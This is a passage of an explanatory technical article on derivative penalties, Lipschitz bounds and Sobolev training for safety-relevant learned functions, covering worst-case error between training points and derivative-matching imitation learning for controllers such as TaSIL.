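# Derivative penalties and smoothness constraints on learned functions for safety

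## Learned functions, training points and the norms that measure error

A smoothness constraint on a learned function limits how quickly its output can change with its input. A derivative penalty adds a term to the training objective that penalizes slopes that are too steep or that differ from the slopes of a known target. Researchers apply both to machine-learning systems whose errors could do damage, such as controllers for drones and robots, scoring functions that steer the training of other systems, and functions used to certify that a machine will stay out of danger. In each case, researchers have checked the function at finitely many inputs and want to know how it behaves at all the others.

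A policy is a function from what a system observes to the action it takes, for example from a drone's position and velocity to the thrust of its motors. A reward model is a learned function that scores behaviour, and developers train a policy to earn high scores from it. Both are usually neural networks, which pass the input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies what it receives by a matrix of adjustable numbers (the weights) and then applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry of the result. The most common one, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs come close to known values at a finite list of inputs. A training point is any input at which somebody has fitted or checked the function.

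Fitting the training points perfectly does not constrain the function anywhere else. *Remarks on Lipschitz-Minimal Interpolation* (2026), by de Oliveira, Wang and colleagues, shows this by adding one more point to an arbitrary data set, very close to an existing point but with an absurd output, and fitting a function to all of them. The function has zero error on the original data but still gives an absurd output very close to a training point. Fitting the slopes at the training points as well does not solve the problem. *Sobolev Training for Neural Networks* (2017) proves that, for any values and derivatives prescribed at a finite set of points, some ReLU network matches them all. Any conclusion about the function between the training points therefore requires a further assumption, usually about how steep the function is.

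### Average error, largest error and slope

Suppose a learned function on the interval from 0 to 1 agrees with its target except for one triangular spike, 1 unit high and 0.002 wide at the base. The average error, which is the expected difference over a distribution of inputs (here uniform), is 0.001. The sup norm of the difference, which is the largest gap over a stated set of inputs, is 1. The model looks nearly perfect if only the average is reported, but it is useless to someone operating at the tip of the spike.

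Trained networks behave this way too, if less dramatically. In *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) fitted a network to 1,000 samples of a wavy function of one variable. Its average error was 0.0028 and its largest error was 0.19, nearly seventy times as much. They name two cases where a low average error is not enough: security-critical uses, and uses where the inputs in operation are distributed differently from those in training. Policies and reward models can both face this change in distribution. A policy's actions determine which states it encounters next (closed-loop operation), and training against a reward model amounts to a search for inputs with unusually high scores.

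The Jacobian and the Lipschitz constant both measure a function's slope. The Jacobian is the matrix of first derivatives of a function's outputs with respect to its inputs. For f(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ − 4x₂ it is the single row (3, −4), and for any function with one output it is the gradient. The Lipschitz constant is the smallest L such that two outputs never differ by more than L times the distance between their inputs. For the same f it is 5, the length of the vector (3, −4). The Lipschitz constant equals the largest norm that the Jacobian reaches anywhere, by a classical theorem of Rademacher that Scaman and Virmaux (2018) recall in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*.

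A Sobolev norm counts differences in derivatives as well as in values. The strict first-order version adds the largest difference in value to the largest difference in slope. The spike climbs 1 unit over a distance of 0.001, so its slope is 1,000 and its Sobolev norm is 1,001. (Other versions average both differences, and inherit the weakness of averages.)

### Close in value, far apart in slope

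A small sup norm says nothing about slope. Take any smooth function f and add a fast, shallow ripple:

g(x) = f(x) + ε sin(x/ε²)

The sine stays between −1 and 1, so g and f differ by at most ε. The derivative of the ripple is (1/ε) cos(x/ε²), so the slopes of g and f differ by up to 1/ε. With ε = 0.01, the values differ by at most 0.01, but the slopes differ by up to 100. As ε shrinks, the maximum difference in value approaches zero while the maximum difference in slope grows without limit.

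Whether the ripple does harm depends on how g is used. If a program only reads values of g, the only effect is an error of 0.01. But an optimiser that follows the gradient of g will climb ripples that f does not have, and a feedback controller built on g will overreact to a change of 0.0003 in its input, which is enough to move from the top of a ripple to the bottom.

If the slopes of two functions on the unit interval differ by at most δ everywhere, and the functions agree at a single point, then their values also differ by at most δ everywhere. Closeness in the Sobolev norm is therefore a stronger requirement than closeness in value alone, and meeting it can take a larger network. *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU neural networks in $W^{s,p}$ norms* (Gühring, Kutyniok and Petersen, 2019) considers targets on a d-dimensional cube with n bounded derivatives. On the order of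 ε^(−d/n) weights are enough to reach accuracy ε in value. To reach that accuracy in both value and slope, the paper's construction uses on the order of ε^(−d/(n−1)). For d = n = 2 and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 100 weights for value alone and 10,000 for value and slope.

### What a Lipschitz constant buys between the points

Call the target g and the learned function f. Suppose they differ by at most ε at every training point, every input of interest lies within a distance h of some training point, and their Lipschitz constants are L₁ for f and L₂ for g. Pick any input x and let p be the training point nearest to it. Getting from f(x) to g(x) takes three steps. From f(x) to f(p) the value changes by at most L₁h, from f(p) to g(p) by at most ε, and from g(p) to g(x) by at most L₂h. Adding them up:

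|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε + (L₁ + L₂)h

With ε = 0.01, L₁ = L₂ = 5 and h = 0.01, the two functions differ by at most 0.01 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.11 everywhere. The distance to the data accounts for 0.10 of this bound, which would remain even if the training error were zero. De Oliveira and colleagues prove the same inequality with one more term for noise in the data, and call h the covering radius.

L₂ is hard to determine because it is a property of the target function. The steepest slope between any two data points gives a lower bound on L₂, but not an upper bound. The upper bound has to be an assumption, based on physics or on knowledge of how the target was produced.

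A better method can reduce the worst-case error from the same data by at most a factor of two. Suppose the data values are exact and the target's Lipschitz constant is known to be at most M. *Fitting scattered data with optional monotonicity constraints on GPU* (2026) describes the interpolant with the smallest worst-case error. Each data point gives an upper bound on the target that rises at slope M with distance from the point, and the lowest of these bounds at x is the highest value the target could take there. The lowest possible value comes from the corresponding lower bounds. The interpolant lies halfway between the two, so its error is at most M times the distance to the nearest data point, which is at most 0.05 for M = 5 and h = 0.01. No method can do better in the worst case. If every data value is zero, the target could still be either Mh or −Mh at the point farthest from the data,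 so any prediction there could be wrong by at least Mh.

So everything depends on h, and small values of h require impractically many training points as the number of inputs grows. If we divide the unit cube in d dimensions into cells of side s and put a training point at the centre of each, the inputs farthest from a training point are at the corners of the cells, at a distance of s√d/2. Setting this distance equal to h gives (√d/(2h))^d points. For h = 0.01, that is 50 points in one dimension, 5,000 in two, about 650,000 in three and about 10²² in ten. Any layout, not just a grid, needs at least 4 × 10¹⁹ points in ten dimensions, because balls of radius 0.01 around the points have to cover the whole cube. Ten is not a large number of inputs, since a drone's position, velocity, orientation and rates of rotation already make twelve.

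Berner and colleagues show that the problem extends beyond grids and this particular inequality. They assume only that the target is a ReLU network of known size with bounded weights. The number of samples any algorithm needs to recover it to a given accuracy in the sup norm then grows exponentially with the input dimension, even if the algorithm chooses each sample based on the earlier ones. With 15 inputs, seven layers and weights no larger than 2, an accuracy of about 0.001 would take more samples than there are atoms in the universe. For average error, the number grows only polynomially. The theorem does not rule out needing fewer samples for targets with more structure, such as a polynomial in one variable, which needs only slightly more samples than its degree. De Oliveira and colleagues note that in many applications the inputs that actually occur may lie near a surface of much lower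 dimension than the full input space, which would also make the problem easier.

### Choosing the flattest function that fits

The covering bound depends on the learned function's Lipschitz constant, L₁, which can be arbitrarily large for an ordinary interpolant. *Remarks on Lipschitz-Minimal Interpolation* proposes choosing, among all functions that fit the data to within ε, one with the smallest possible Lipschitz constant. If ε is at least as large as the noise, the target also fits the data, so this minimum cannot exceed the target's Lipschitz constant, L₂. The covering bound then gives an error of at most 2(L₂h + ε) for any such minimal function. This bound grows linearly with distance from the data and with the noise, and more data soon stops helping unless the data is also cleaner. For N training points drawn at random from an n-dimensional cube, the distance term shrinks like (log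 N / N)^(1/n), so halving it in ten dimensions takes roughly a thousand times as much data.

De Oliveira and colleagues tried an approximate version on a small problem, learning the equations of motion of a stable system with three variables from 527 training points. An ordinary network fitted these points to within 0.001, but its largest error over 10,000 test points was 2.95, and its steepest slope was at least 76. The steepest slope in the data was 4.3. A network with a trained limit on its Lipschitz constant fitted the data more closely, with a largest test error of 0.34 and a certified Lipschitz constant of at most 5.4. In a sample simulation, the system learned by the ordinary network came to rest in the wrong place.

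The experiment also indicates how conservative the theory is. The 527 points lie in a box of volume 320, so comparing volumes shows that h is at least 0.52 and the covering bound is at least about 4.5. The observed error was less than a tenth of that, so the guarantee explains only a small part of how well the method worked here.

### Matching, penalising and limiting derivatives

There are three main ways to act on a network's slopes, and they ask for different things.

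Derivative matching, also known as Sobolev training, needs a target whose derivatives somebody can compute or measure. A common case is a large trained network that serves as the teacher of a smaller one. The training loss then sums, over the training points xᵢ,

|f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)|² + λ‖J_f(xᵢ) − J_g(xᵢ)‖²

where J stands for the Jacobian and λ sets the weight of the second term. When the Jacobian is too large to compute in full, comparing the two along a random direction at each step is a cheap substitute. In *Sobolev Training for Neural Networks*, derivative matching cut the test error on six of seven standard benchmark functions, often by orders of magnitude. The exception was Ackley's function, a surface so bumpy that the slopes at a few points mislead about the shape in between.

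A gradient penalty needs no target derivatives. In its simplest form, it replaces the second term with λ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖², which pulls the slope towards zero only at the points where training evaluates the penalty. A Lipschitz constraint is a limit that the network's construction enforces for all inputs and any weights.

If the target has a true slope of 5, matching pulls the learned slope towards 5. A penalty pulls it below 5, and the fit to the data pulls it back up. A constraint that caps the slope at 10 allows a slope of 5, while a cap of 3 makes an accurate fit impossible. Only the constraint gives a valid L₁ for the covering bound without further work. Matching can give a tighter bound when both functions are smooth enough. If the slopes agree exactly at the training points, and the gradients of f and g have Lipschitz constants M₁ and M₂, then the error is at most ε + (M₁ + M₂)h²/2. For M₁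 = M₂ = 5 and the earlier ε and h, this is 0.0105, compared with 0.11 from the covering bound. A ReLU network does not meet the smoothness condition, since its gradient jumps at every kink.

All three tools concern the input gradient, the derivative of the function's output with respect to its input. Training algorithms follow the parameter gradient, the derivative with respect to the weights, and limiting the parameter gradient does not by itself limit the input gradient. For f(x) = wx, the input gradient is w and the parameter gradient is x. With w = 1,000 and x = 0.001, the input gradient is a million times the parameter gradient.

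Parameter gradients and input gradients are still related. *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* (2023) proves that input gradients are at most parameter gradients times a factor that depends on the first layer's weights and the size of the inputs. In the example of wx, the factor is w/x, or a million, so the theorem holds but allows a large input gradient even when the parameter gradient is small. *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* (2021) reports a strong correlation between the two across most of its trained networks, including a 14-layer image classifier. A designer may reasonably expect the two to fall together, but a safety argument cannot rely on it.

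### The product of the layers' spectral norms

The covering bound requires a value for L₁, which ordinary training does not provide. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) notes that slopes measured at data points give a lower bound on L₁, but a guarantee needs an upper bound. Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing L₁ exactly is NP-hard even for two-layer networks, so no efficient algorithm exists unless P = NP. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that for three-layer networks, even approximating L₁ to within any constant factor is NP-hard.

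The simplest upper limit comes from following two nearby inputs through the network. Multiplying by a matrix W stretches the distance between them by at most the spectral norm of W, its largest singular value. The ReLU never stretches a distance at all. The layers act one after another, so their stretch factors multiply:

L₁ ≤ ‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖ × … × ‖W_K‖

Each factor takes little computation, and *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Syed and Hu, 2025) calls the product arguably the most popular Lipschitz bound for large networks.

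The product bound can also be far too high. Suppose the first layer multiplies one coordinate by 10 and the other by 0.1, and the second layer does the reverse. Both spectral norms are 10, so the product is 100, yet the network as a whole stretches nothing, because each coordinate is multiplied by 10 once and by 0.1 once. Trained networks show the same effect on a larger scale. Scaman and Virmaux trained networks on a problem with two inputs, few enough for a grid search to come close to the true constant. With four layers, the product was 33 and the search found about 6.6. With ten layers, the product was 19,248 and the search found about 17. At h = 0.01, the ten-layer product contributes 192 to the covering bound, while the search estimate contributes 0.17. For AlexNet, an early image classifier, the product was 36 million, and nobody knows the true constant. *The multiplicative Lipschitz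 bound as an inductive bias* (2026) collects reports of overestimates by factors from 100 to more than 10²⁰.

LipSDP gives a tighter limit than the product because it uses the fact that the slope of a ReLU always lies between 0 and 1, while the product uses only the fact that a ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs. However, LipSDP has to solve a large optimisation problem, and Syed and Hu describe scaling it to very large networks as an open question. Their own formulas fall between the product and LipSDP in both computation and tightness.

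The product is more useful as a design rule than as a measurement. If every layer's spectral norm is at most one, the network has a Lipschitz constant of at most one, and scaling the output by L changes that limit to L. *Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants* (2026) calls this a simple and direct approach, but limiting the product restricts what a network can express more than limiting the true constant would. De Oliveira and colleagues compared these plain layers with a more elaborate design on their three-variable system, using training to lower the limit as far as possible. The plain layers ended with a certificate of 8.0 and the elaborate ones with 5.4. The plain version was slightly more accurate on the test points, with a largest error of 0.29 against 0.34.

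## Copying an expert controller by matching its derivatives

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy an expert, such as a human driver or a slow but reliable control program. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, developers record the states the expert visits and the actions it takes there, then fit a network to those pairs. A good expert rarely strays from its course, so the data contain few examples of how to return to it.

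A system with one state variable is enough to show what can go wrong. Let x be the distance from a target position and u the correction that the controller applies at each step:

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t)

The expert applies u = −0.5x, which halves the distance to the target at every step. If every demonstration starts at the target, the expert stays there, and all the data lie at x = 0 with u = 0. A learner that applies u = 0.6x fits these data exactly. But under its control x(t+1) = 1.6x(t), so a disturbance of 0.001 grows to about 12 in 20 steps. The expert would have reduced the same disturbance to about a billionth.

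More demonstrations of this kind would only repeat the same training point, without giving the learner the expert's slope there. Among controllers of the form u = wx, every value of w fits the data at x = 0, but only w = −0.5 also has the right slope. The match does not have to be close, since any w between −2 and 0 brings x back to zero. A gradient penalty would instead pull w towards 0, which gives a controller that never acts and leaves the disturbance at 0.001.

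When a controller is nonlinear, matching the expert's slope at one point constrains its behavior only near that point. For example, the controller u = −0.5x + 10x² has the right slope at zero and corrects a disturbance of 0.001, but it makes any x above 0.05 grow without limit. Derivative matching therefore guarantees nothing away from the data unless the curvature is also bounded.

### Slopes as training data

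Training on derivatives is older than deep learning. The method in *Explanation-Based Neural Network Learning for Robot Control* (Mitchell and Thrun, 1992) takes derivatives from networks that a robot has already trained on earlier tasks. It uses these networks to explain each new training example, then calculates from that explanation how the result would change if the inputs changed slightly. These derivatives guide the fit of the new function. *Integrating Inductive Neural Network Learning and Explanation-Based Learning* (Thrun and Mitchell, 1993) reported that the method needed significantly fewer examples than ordinary training on a simulated robot task, and that it tolerated earlier networks of very uneven quality.

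*Sobolev Training for Neural Networks* applied derivative matching to policy distillation, in which a small network learns to reproduce the policy of a larger one. The larger networks played the Atari games Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. Each network takes four greyscale frames of 84 by 84 pixels and returns a probability for each action. Space Invaders has six actions, so the full Jacobian has about 169,000 entries for every training point.

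The method therefore compares the two Jacobians only along random directions. It draws a random vector v of length one, with one entry per action, and uses it to combine the network's log-probabilities into a single number. It then compares the gradient of that number for the two networks. The loss at a state s is

D(π(s), π*(s)) + α‖∇ₛ(v · log π(s)) − ∇ₛ(v · log π*(s))‖

where π is the small network, π* is the large one, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) and α sets the weight of the slopes. With a new v each time, the comparison covers every direction in the long run. For six actions, the squared mismatch along a random direction is on average one sixth of the squared mismatch of the whole Jacobian.

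The researchers split 100,000 frames of the large network's play by episode into training and test sets. On the test frames from Breakout and Space Invaders, small networks trained with the large network's derivatives matched its action probabilities clearly better than those trained without them, especially when there were few training frames. The difference was small in Pong, where the large network's policy is close to uniform most of the time because the player's actions don't matter while the ball is far away.

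All of these test frames came from the large network's own play, so the experiment measures how well the small networks agree with it on states it visits. The controller u = 0.6x passes that kind of test perfectly.

*Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching* (2018) gives another reason to expect slopes to help, by treating derivative matching as training on noisy inputs. Suppose we add Gaussian noise of size σ to every training input and ask the expert what it would do at the noisy input. For small σ, each policy's output changes by roughly its Jacobian times the noise, so the average squared error is approximately

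‖π(x) − π*(x)‖² + σ²‖J_π(x) − J_π*(x)‖²

This is the derivative-matching loss with λ = σ². Matching the Jacobian at a training point thus has about the same effect as training on many labelled examples around it, including examples of how the expert recovers from small deviations. However, the same paper also reports that in transfer learning, where a network trained on one task helps with another, distillation methods still did much worse than using the pre-trained network directly.

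### Error inside a tube around the expert's path

*TaSIL* (Taylor Series Imitation Learning; Pfrommer, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows when matching derivatives at the expert's states guarantees good behaviour in closed loop. It measures failure by the imitation gap, which is the largest distance at any time step between the learner's path and the expert's when both start in the same state and each runs on its own.

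They treat the learner's run as a run of the expert with disturbances. At every state the learner reaches, its action equals the action the expert would take there plus some error Δ. If the expert can absorb errors of that size, the learner's path has to stay near the expert's. Control theorists call the required property incremental input-to-state stability. Take two runs under the expert, one from state a with disturbances Δ added to its actions and one from state b without any. The system has the property if, for all such runs,

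distance at time t ≤ β(‖a − b‖, t) + γ(largest ‖Δ‖ up to then)

The function β describes how a difference in starting states fades with time. The function γ, called the gain, is zero when there is no disturbance and rises with the size of the disturbance. It limits the effect of the disturbances however long the run lasts.

For the expert that halves x, a disturbance of size s at every step shifts x by at most s + s/2 + s/4 + … = 2s. So the gain is γ(s) = 2s, and an initial difference halves at every step.

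Now draw a tube of radius ε around the expert's path, containing every state within ε of it. Let γ⁻¹(ε) be the size of disturbance whose effect is at most ε, which is ε/2 for the halving expert. The central proposition of *TaSIL* is that if the two policies differ by at most γ⁻¹(ε) everywhere in the tube, then the imitation gap is at most ε. The proof goes step by step. Both runs start in the same state. If the learner has stayed in the tube so far, all its errors so far were at most γ⁻¹(ε). The stability property then puts its next state within ε of the expert's, which is inside the tube again. (When the expert absorbs only disturbances below some size η, the errors have to stay below η as well.)

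Closeness in the sup norm is therefore sufficient if the expert is robust and the closeness holds over the whole tube, but not if it holds only on the expert's path. The learner u = 0.6x has zero error on the path, but at any distance ε from it the error is 1.1ε, more than twice the permitted 0.5ε. A learner can also drift away without an external disturbance. For example, u = 0.6x + 0.001 is within 0.001 of the expert at the training point, but starting from exactly x = 0, it is about 20 away from the expert's path after 20 steps. A 2025 lower bound on smooth imitators shows that making the learner smooth doesn't solve the problem by itself.

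The tube proposition also promises less than it may appear to. Consider

u = −0.5x + 0.01 sin(200x)

This controller differs from the expert by at most 0.01 at every state. With γ(s) = 2s, the proposition gives an imitation gap of at most 0.02, and x ends up within 0.02 of the target from any starting point. But the point x = 0, where the expert comes to rest, is no longer stable. The slope of the sine term there is 2, so very close to zero, x(t+1) is about 2.5x(t). A system started at 0.001 moves away from the target and eventually alternates between about 0.0105 and 0.0139.

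A small sup norm over all states thus keeps the system near the target but doesn't guarantee that it stays at rest there. Preserving the rest point requires a condition on slopes, such as closeness in the Sobolev norm. If the ripple were 0.01 sin(40x), its slope at zero would be 0.4, so each step near the target would multiply x by about 0.9 and the system would still settle at the target. Permanent motion of about 0.01 could be harmless in a thermostat but unacceptable in a surgical robot.

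### How many derivatives to match

The tube condition concerns states the expert never visited, so demonstrations cannot check it directly. A Taylor expansion connects it to the data. Let e₀ be the largest difference between the two policies on the expert's path, let e₁ be the largest difference between their Jacobians there, and suppose that neither Jacobian changes faster than L per unit of distance. At any state within ε of the path, the policies then differ by at most

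e₀ + e₁ε + Lε²

If the gain is linear, γ(s) = Gs, the tube condition allows a difference of ε/G. Pfrommer and colleagues prove that in this case the imitation gap is at most 8Ge₀, provided e₁ is at most 1/(4G) and e₀ is at most 1/(16G²L). We can check this by setting ε = 8Ge₀. Then e₀ is an eighth of the allowed difference, e₁ε is at most a quarter of it and Lε² is at most half, so their sum is within the limit.

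For the halving expert, G = 2. With L = 1, the learner must match the expert's slopes to within 0.125 and its actions to within about 0.016. The gap is then at most 16 times the action error, so an action error of 0.001 leads to a gap of at most 0.016 over any number of steps. The controller u = 0.6x + 0.001 had the same error at the training point but ended up about 20 away. The slope condition is stricter than this example requires, since the system would also have been stable with a slope error of 0.4.

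The formula also shows why accurate actions alone are not enough. If only Lipschitz constants bound the slopes, the middle term can be as large as the sum of those constants times ε. The allowance is also proportional to ε, so shrinking the tube reduces both by the same factor. Driving e₀ to zero does not help if the middle term alone exceeds the allowance.

The number of derivatives the theory requires depends on how the gain behaves for small disturbances. Suppose γ(s) = Csᵛ. The permitted difference in the tube is then proportional to ε^(1/v). If the learner matches the actions and the first p derivatives exactly, the remaining difference is at most proportional to ε^(p+1). For a narrow enough tube, this is below the permitted difference whenever p + 1 is greater than 1/v. An expert with v = 1 therefore requires one derivative. An expert with v = 1/2 requires two, because small errors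 in the copy have larger effects. With C = 1, for example, a disturbance of 0.0001 can push the system 0.01 off course.

If v is greater than 1, matching actions on the path, as plain behaviour cloning does, is enough, provided both policies have a finite Lipschitz constant and the action error is small enough. Few physical controllers have v greater than 1, because the gain is at least linear whenever a small change in the action moves the next state by a proportional amount, as with most motors. In those cases, the theory requires matching at least one derivative as well.

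Pfrommer and colleagues tested these thresholds on an artificial system with ten state variables, whose gain they could set to 5sᵛ for any v between 0.05 and 3. They trained learners on 20 demonstrations of 100 steps each, matching zero, one or two of the expert's derivatives. According to the theory, these three versions should begin to fail as v drops below 1, 1/2 and 1/3 respectively. Performance did start to deteriorate near those values, and the learners that matched derivatives stayed close to the expert on much less robust systems than the learner that matched none. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the system was built to have exactly the gain that the theorem assumes.

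### Demonstrations, finite differences and simulated robots

So far e₀ and e₁ have referred to a single starting state. In practice a developer has n demonstrations from random starting states and wants the policy to work from a new one. If the learner's class of functions includes the expert, the expected error in actions and derivatives on a new expert path falls roughly like 1/n. Dividing that error by δ gives a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ, and the gain converts this into a bound on the gap between paths. Keeping the gap to at most ε takes about ε^(−1/v)/δ demonstrations, ignoring constants and logarithms. The table applies this to a gap of 0.01 with a failure probability of 10 percent.

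| Gain for small disturbances | Derivatives to match | Demonstrations, up to constants |
|---|---|---|
| s² | none | 100 |
| s | first | 1,000 |
| s^(1/2) | first and second | 100,000 |

Only the ratios between the rows are of much use, because the full bound multiplies every figure by the number of weights in the network and by a universal constant that the proof only shows is below a million. If the learner's class does not include the expert, the error falls like 1/√n, which is much slower.

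A developer can compute the expert's Jacobian if the expert is a neural network, but not if it is a program that only returns actions. *TaSIL* offers a finite-difference version for such experts. At each training state x, it moves a short distance d and compares the changes in the two policies' actions:

‖[π*(x + d) − π*(x)] − [π(x + d) − π(x)]‖

With steps of length s along every coordinate, the Jacobian error is at most M/s + sL, where M measures the combined mismatch in these changes. If M = 0.0001 and L = 1, a step of 0.01 gives a bound of 0.02. A step ten times longer or shorter gives about 0.1, because long steps add error from curvature and short steps magnify small mismatches. This method needs the expert's output at states it did not visit, which a control program can provide but a recording of a human driver cannot.

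The larger experiments used MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The experts were networks trained by reinforcement learning to control simulated bodies. These ranged from Walker2d and HalfCheetah, each with 17 state variables and 6 motor commands, to Ant (111 and 8) and Humanoid (376 and 17). Pfrommer and colleagues tested three imitation methods, behaviour cloning, DAgger and DART, with and without a first-derivative term, using 300-step demonstrations and five random seeds for each. DAgger runs the partly trained learner and records what the expert would have done in the states the learner reached. DART disturbs the expert during the demonstrations so that the data include recoveries.

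The derivative term substantially reduced the number of demonstrations needed on all the harder tasks. On Swimmer, an easier task with a very robust expert, almost every method came close to the expert with or without derivatives. With the derivative term, behaviour cloning nearly matched or exceeded plain DAgger and plain DART in every environment. This is the most useful result for safety, because behaviour cloning never has to put a half-trained policy in control of the machine.

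Finite differences did nearly as well as exact Jacobians. On Walker2d and HalfCheetah, one random direction per training point, with a step of 0.01, was enough to match them. On Ant and Humanoid, which have many more state variables, results kept improving as the number of directions rose towards 50.

The comparison counts demonstrations, but a demonstration with derivatives contains far more information than one without. For Humanoid, each training point supplies 17 action values, and the Jacobian adds another 6,392 numbers. The experiments also fall outside the theorems with derivatives, which assume that both policies have continuous derivatives, because the experts were ReLU networks, whose slopes jump. The results support the method in practice, but they do not certify any of these controllers.

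### Derivatives from solvers and models

Many control programs already compute their own derivatives, which makes them suitable experts to copy. A trajectory optimiser, for example, plans a whole sequence of states and actions by repeatedly improving an initial guess. *Accelerating trajectory optimization with Sobolev-trained diffusion policies* (Le Hellard, Nguimatsia Tiofack et al., 2026) uses a solver that also produces feedback gains, the derivatives of each planned action with respect to the current state. The paper trains a policy on the solver's plans and gains, then uses the policy to give the solver better initial guesses.

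Behaviour cloning is harder with plans from a solver because they contain no mistakes. People who demonstrate a task by hand wobble and correct themselves, and their corrections teach the policy how to recover. A solver's plan may pass just beside an obstacle without touching it, so the data don't show what to do after contact. Le Hellard and colleagues needed at most a few hundred solver plans, while an earlier project trained a similar policy for a quadrotor drone on about 200,000, which took 20 hours to compute on 200 processor cores.

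The policy is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in several steps to produce a block of future actions or states. The chain rule gives the target derivatives for a whole block by multiplying the derivatives of successive time steps. Matching the derivatives of the final output did not work in practice, but matching them at every noise-removal step did. Each comparison used one random direction, and training took about twice as long per pass through the data.

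On simulated pendulums, a six-joint robot arm and a quadrotor, the policy usually needed 5 to 10 times fewer plans than the same diffusion model without derivatives. It learned to swing up a single pendulum from three plans, a task the plain version failed altogether. When the plain version drifted off course or came too close to an obstacle, it often got worse, while the version with derivatives recovered. This recovery is not guaranteed, because the training loss contains no term for obstacles.

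The paper's headline result, a reduction in solving time by a factor of 2 to 20, excludes the time the policy takes to produce its guess. On the double pendulum, the solver alone took 4.1 seconds on average and failed to converge in 80 percent of cases. With a guess from a policy that replanned at every step, the solver took 0.22 seconds, but producing the guess took 9.2 seconds. Replanning every nine steps brought the total to 1.6 seconds, about two and a half times faster than the solver alone. On the quadrotor course with nine obstacles, a plain diffusion policy cut solving time from 16.3 to 9.0 seconds, and matching derivatives reduced it further to 7.8 seconds.

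Derivative matching did not make up for an unsuitable network. The researchers also applied it to an ordinary network that maps each state directly to an action. On the easiest version of the robot-arm task, this network succeeded only with 8 to 16 plans and one particular length of training, and otherwise overfitted. On harder tasks it often diverged.

*Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (2025) uses the same approach for model predictive control, in which a controller chooses its action at each time step by solving an optimisation problem. A network that imitates the controller avoids solving this problem during operation. The paper adds the derivative of the controller's action to each training point to reduce the approximation error, and assumes smooth activation functions so that the network's own derivative is continuous.

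The learned function can also be a model of the system that predicts the next state from the current state and action. *Differentiable Information Enhanced Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains such a model on the derivatives of a differentiable simulator, because it then improves the policy by following gradients through the model's predictions. Over a long simulated run, these gradients are products of many Jacobians, so errors in the model's derivatives can compound, as errors in a policy can. Wrong derivatives would move the policy in the wrong direction even if the model's predictions were accurate.

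Even when a learned controller closely copies the expert, its guarantee holds only under the conditions of the demonstrations. The sample bound in *TaSIL* assumes that new starting states come from the same distribution as the old ones, and it does not ensure that the expert itself is safe. *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) keeps the derivative-matching loss to handle the shift caused by the learner's own errors, and adds a framework to address other changes in distribution and safety.

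## Why smooth imitators can fail exponentially

Derivative matching needs the expert's slopes, but most recorded demonstrations contain only states and actions. Smoothness is not a reliable substitute for the missing slopes. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that even when the expert, the machine and the learned policy are all smooth, a policy that is accurate on the expert's path can go far wrong just beside it. This can happen even on machines that would settle down without any control.

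### What the theorem assumes

An expert demonstrates an H-step task n times, each time from a random starting state. The learner is given the states and actions but not the dynamics, which determine the next state from the current state and action. It cannot try out actions itself or query the expert further.

The rest of the setting is favourable. The dynamics and the expert are deterministic and have bounded first and second derivatives. The dynamics are also exponentially stable, a strong form of the stability that *TaSIL* requires of the expert. This means that a difference in state or action has an effect of at most Cρᵗ times its size after t steps, for some constants C and ρ < 1. The theorem assumes this both for the machine alone (open-loop stability) and for the machine under the expert's control (closed-loop stability), while *TaSIL* assumes only closed-loop stability.

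The learned policy must choose its action from the current state alone, and its average action must have slopes of at most L and second derivatives of at most M. It may add random noise only if the noise has the same distribution in every state, a condition Simchowitz and colleagues call "simply stochastic". An ordinary smooth network qualifies, with or without Gaussian noise of a fixed size. The theorem applies however the learner arrives at the policy, so it covers behaviour cloning, methods that infer a reward from the demonstrations, and reinforcement learning on recorded data, even when the learner knows the cost function used to evaluate it.

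The training error is the typical difference between the two policies' actions on the expert's own states, added up over the H steps. The execution error is the extra cost of running the learner's policy instead of the expert's. The cost at each step lies between 0 and 1 and changes no faster than the state and action do. Simchowitz and colleagues construct a family of problems in which a smooth learner can always bring the training error down to about ε, where ε shrinks as n grows. But for every learner that returns policies of the permitted kind, at least one problem in the family has an execution error of at least

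constant × min(1.05^H ε, 1/(ML²))

The factor 1.05^H is about 130 for a task of 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200 steps. If ε falls like 1/n, the number of demonstrations needed to keep 1.05^H ε constant doubles with every 14 steps added to the task. A companion theorem shows that large costs occur with at least a fixed probability on tasks where the expert's cost is always zero, so the high average is not due to a few rare runs.

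In earlier results on discrete actions, such as words or chess moves, errors grow at most polynomially with the length of the task. These results assume the learner picks exactly the expert's action most of the time, which is impossible when actions are continuous. For example, from n exact samples of a function with slopes of at most 1 on an interval, a learner can get within about 1/n of the function on average, but in the worst case it almost never matches the exact value at a new point.

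### Two machines with identical demonstrations

The proof starts from two small linear systems with a free parameter. Setting the parameter to 0.4 gives the following pair, where the state has coordinates x and y and the action has components u and v.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Next x | 1.4x + 0.6y + u | −0.9x + 0.6y + u |
| Next y | −0.6x + 0.2y + v | 0.2y + v |
| Expert's u | −1.4x − 0.6y | 0.9x − 0.6y |
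| Expert's v | 0.6x | 0 |

Both systems return to rest if nobody acts on them. Each expert brings x to zero in one step and shrinks y to a fifth of its value.

Suppose every demonstration starts with x = 0. In both systems the expert then applies u = −0.6y and v = 0, and the next state is (0, 0.2y). The demonstrations from A and B are identical, no matter how many there are. They determine how the policy should respond to y but contain no information about how it should respond to x.

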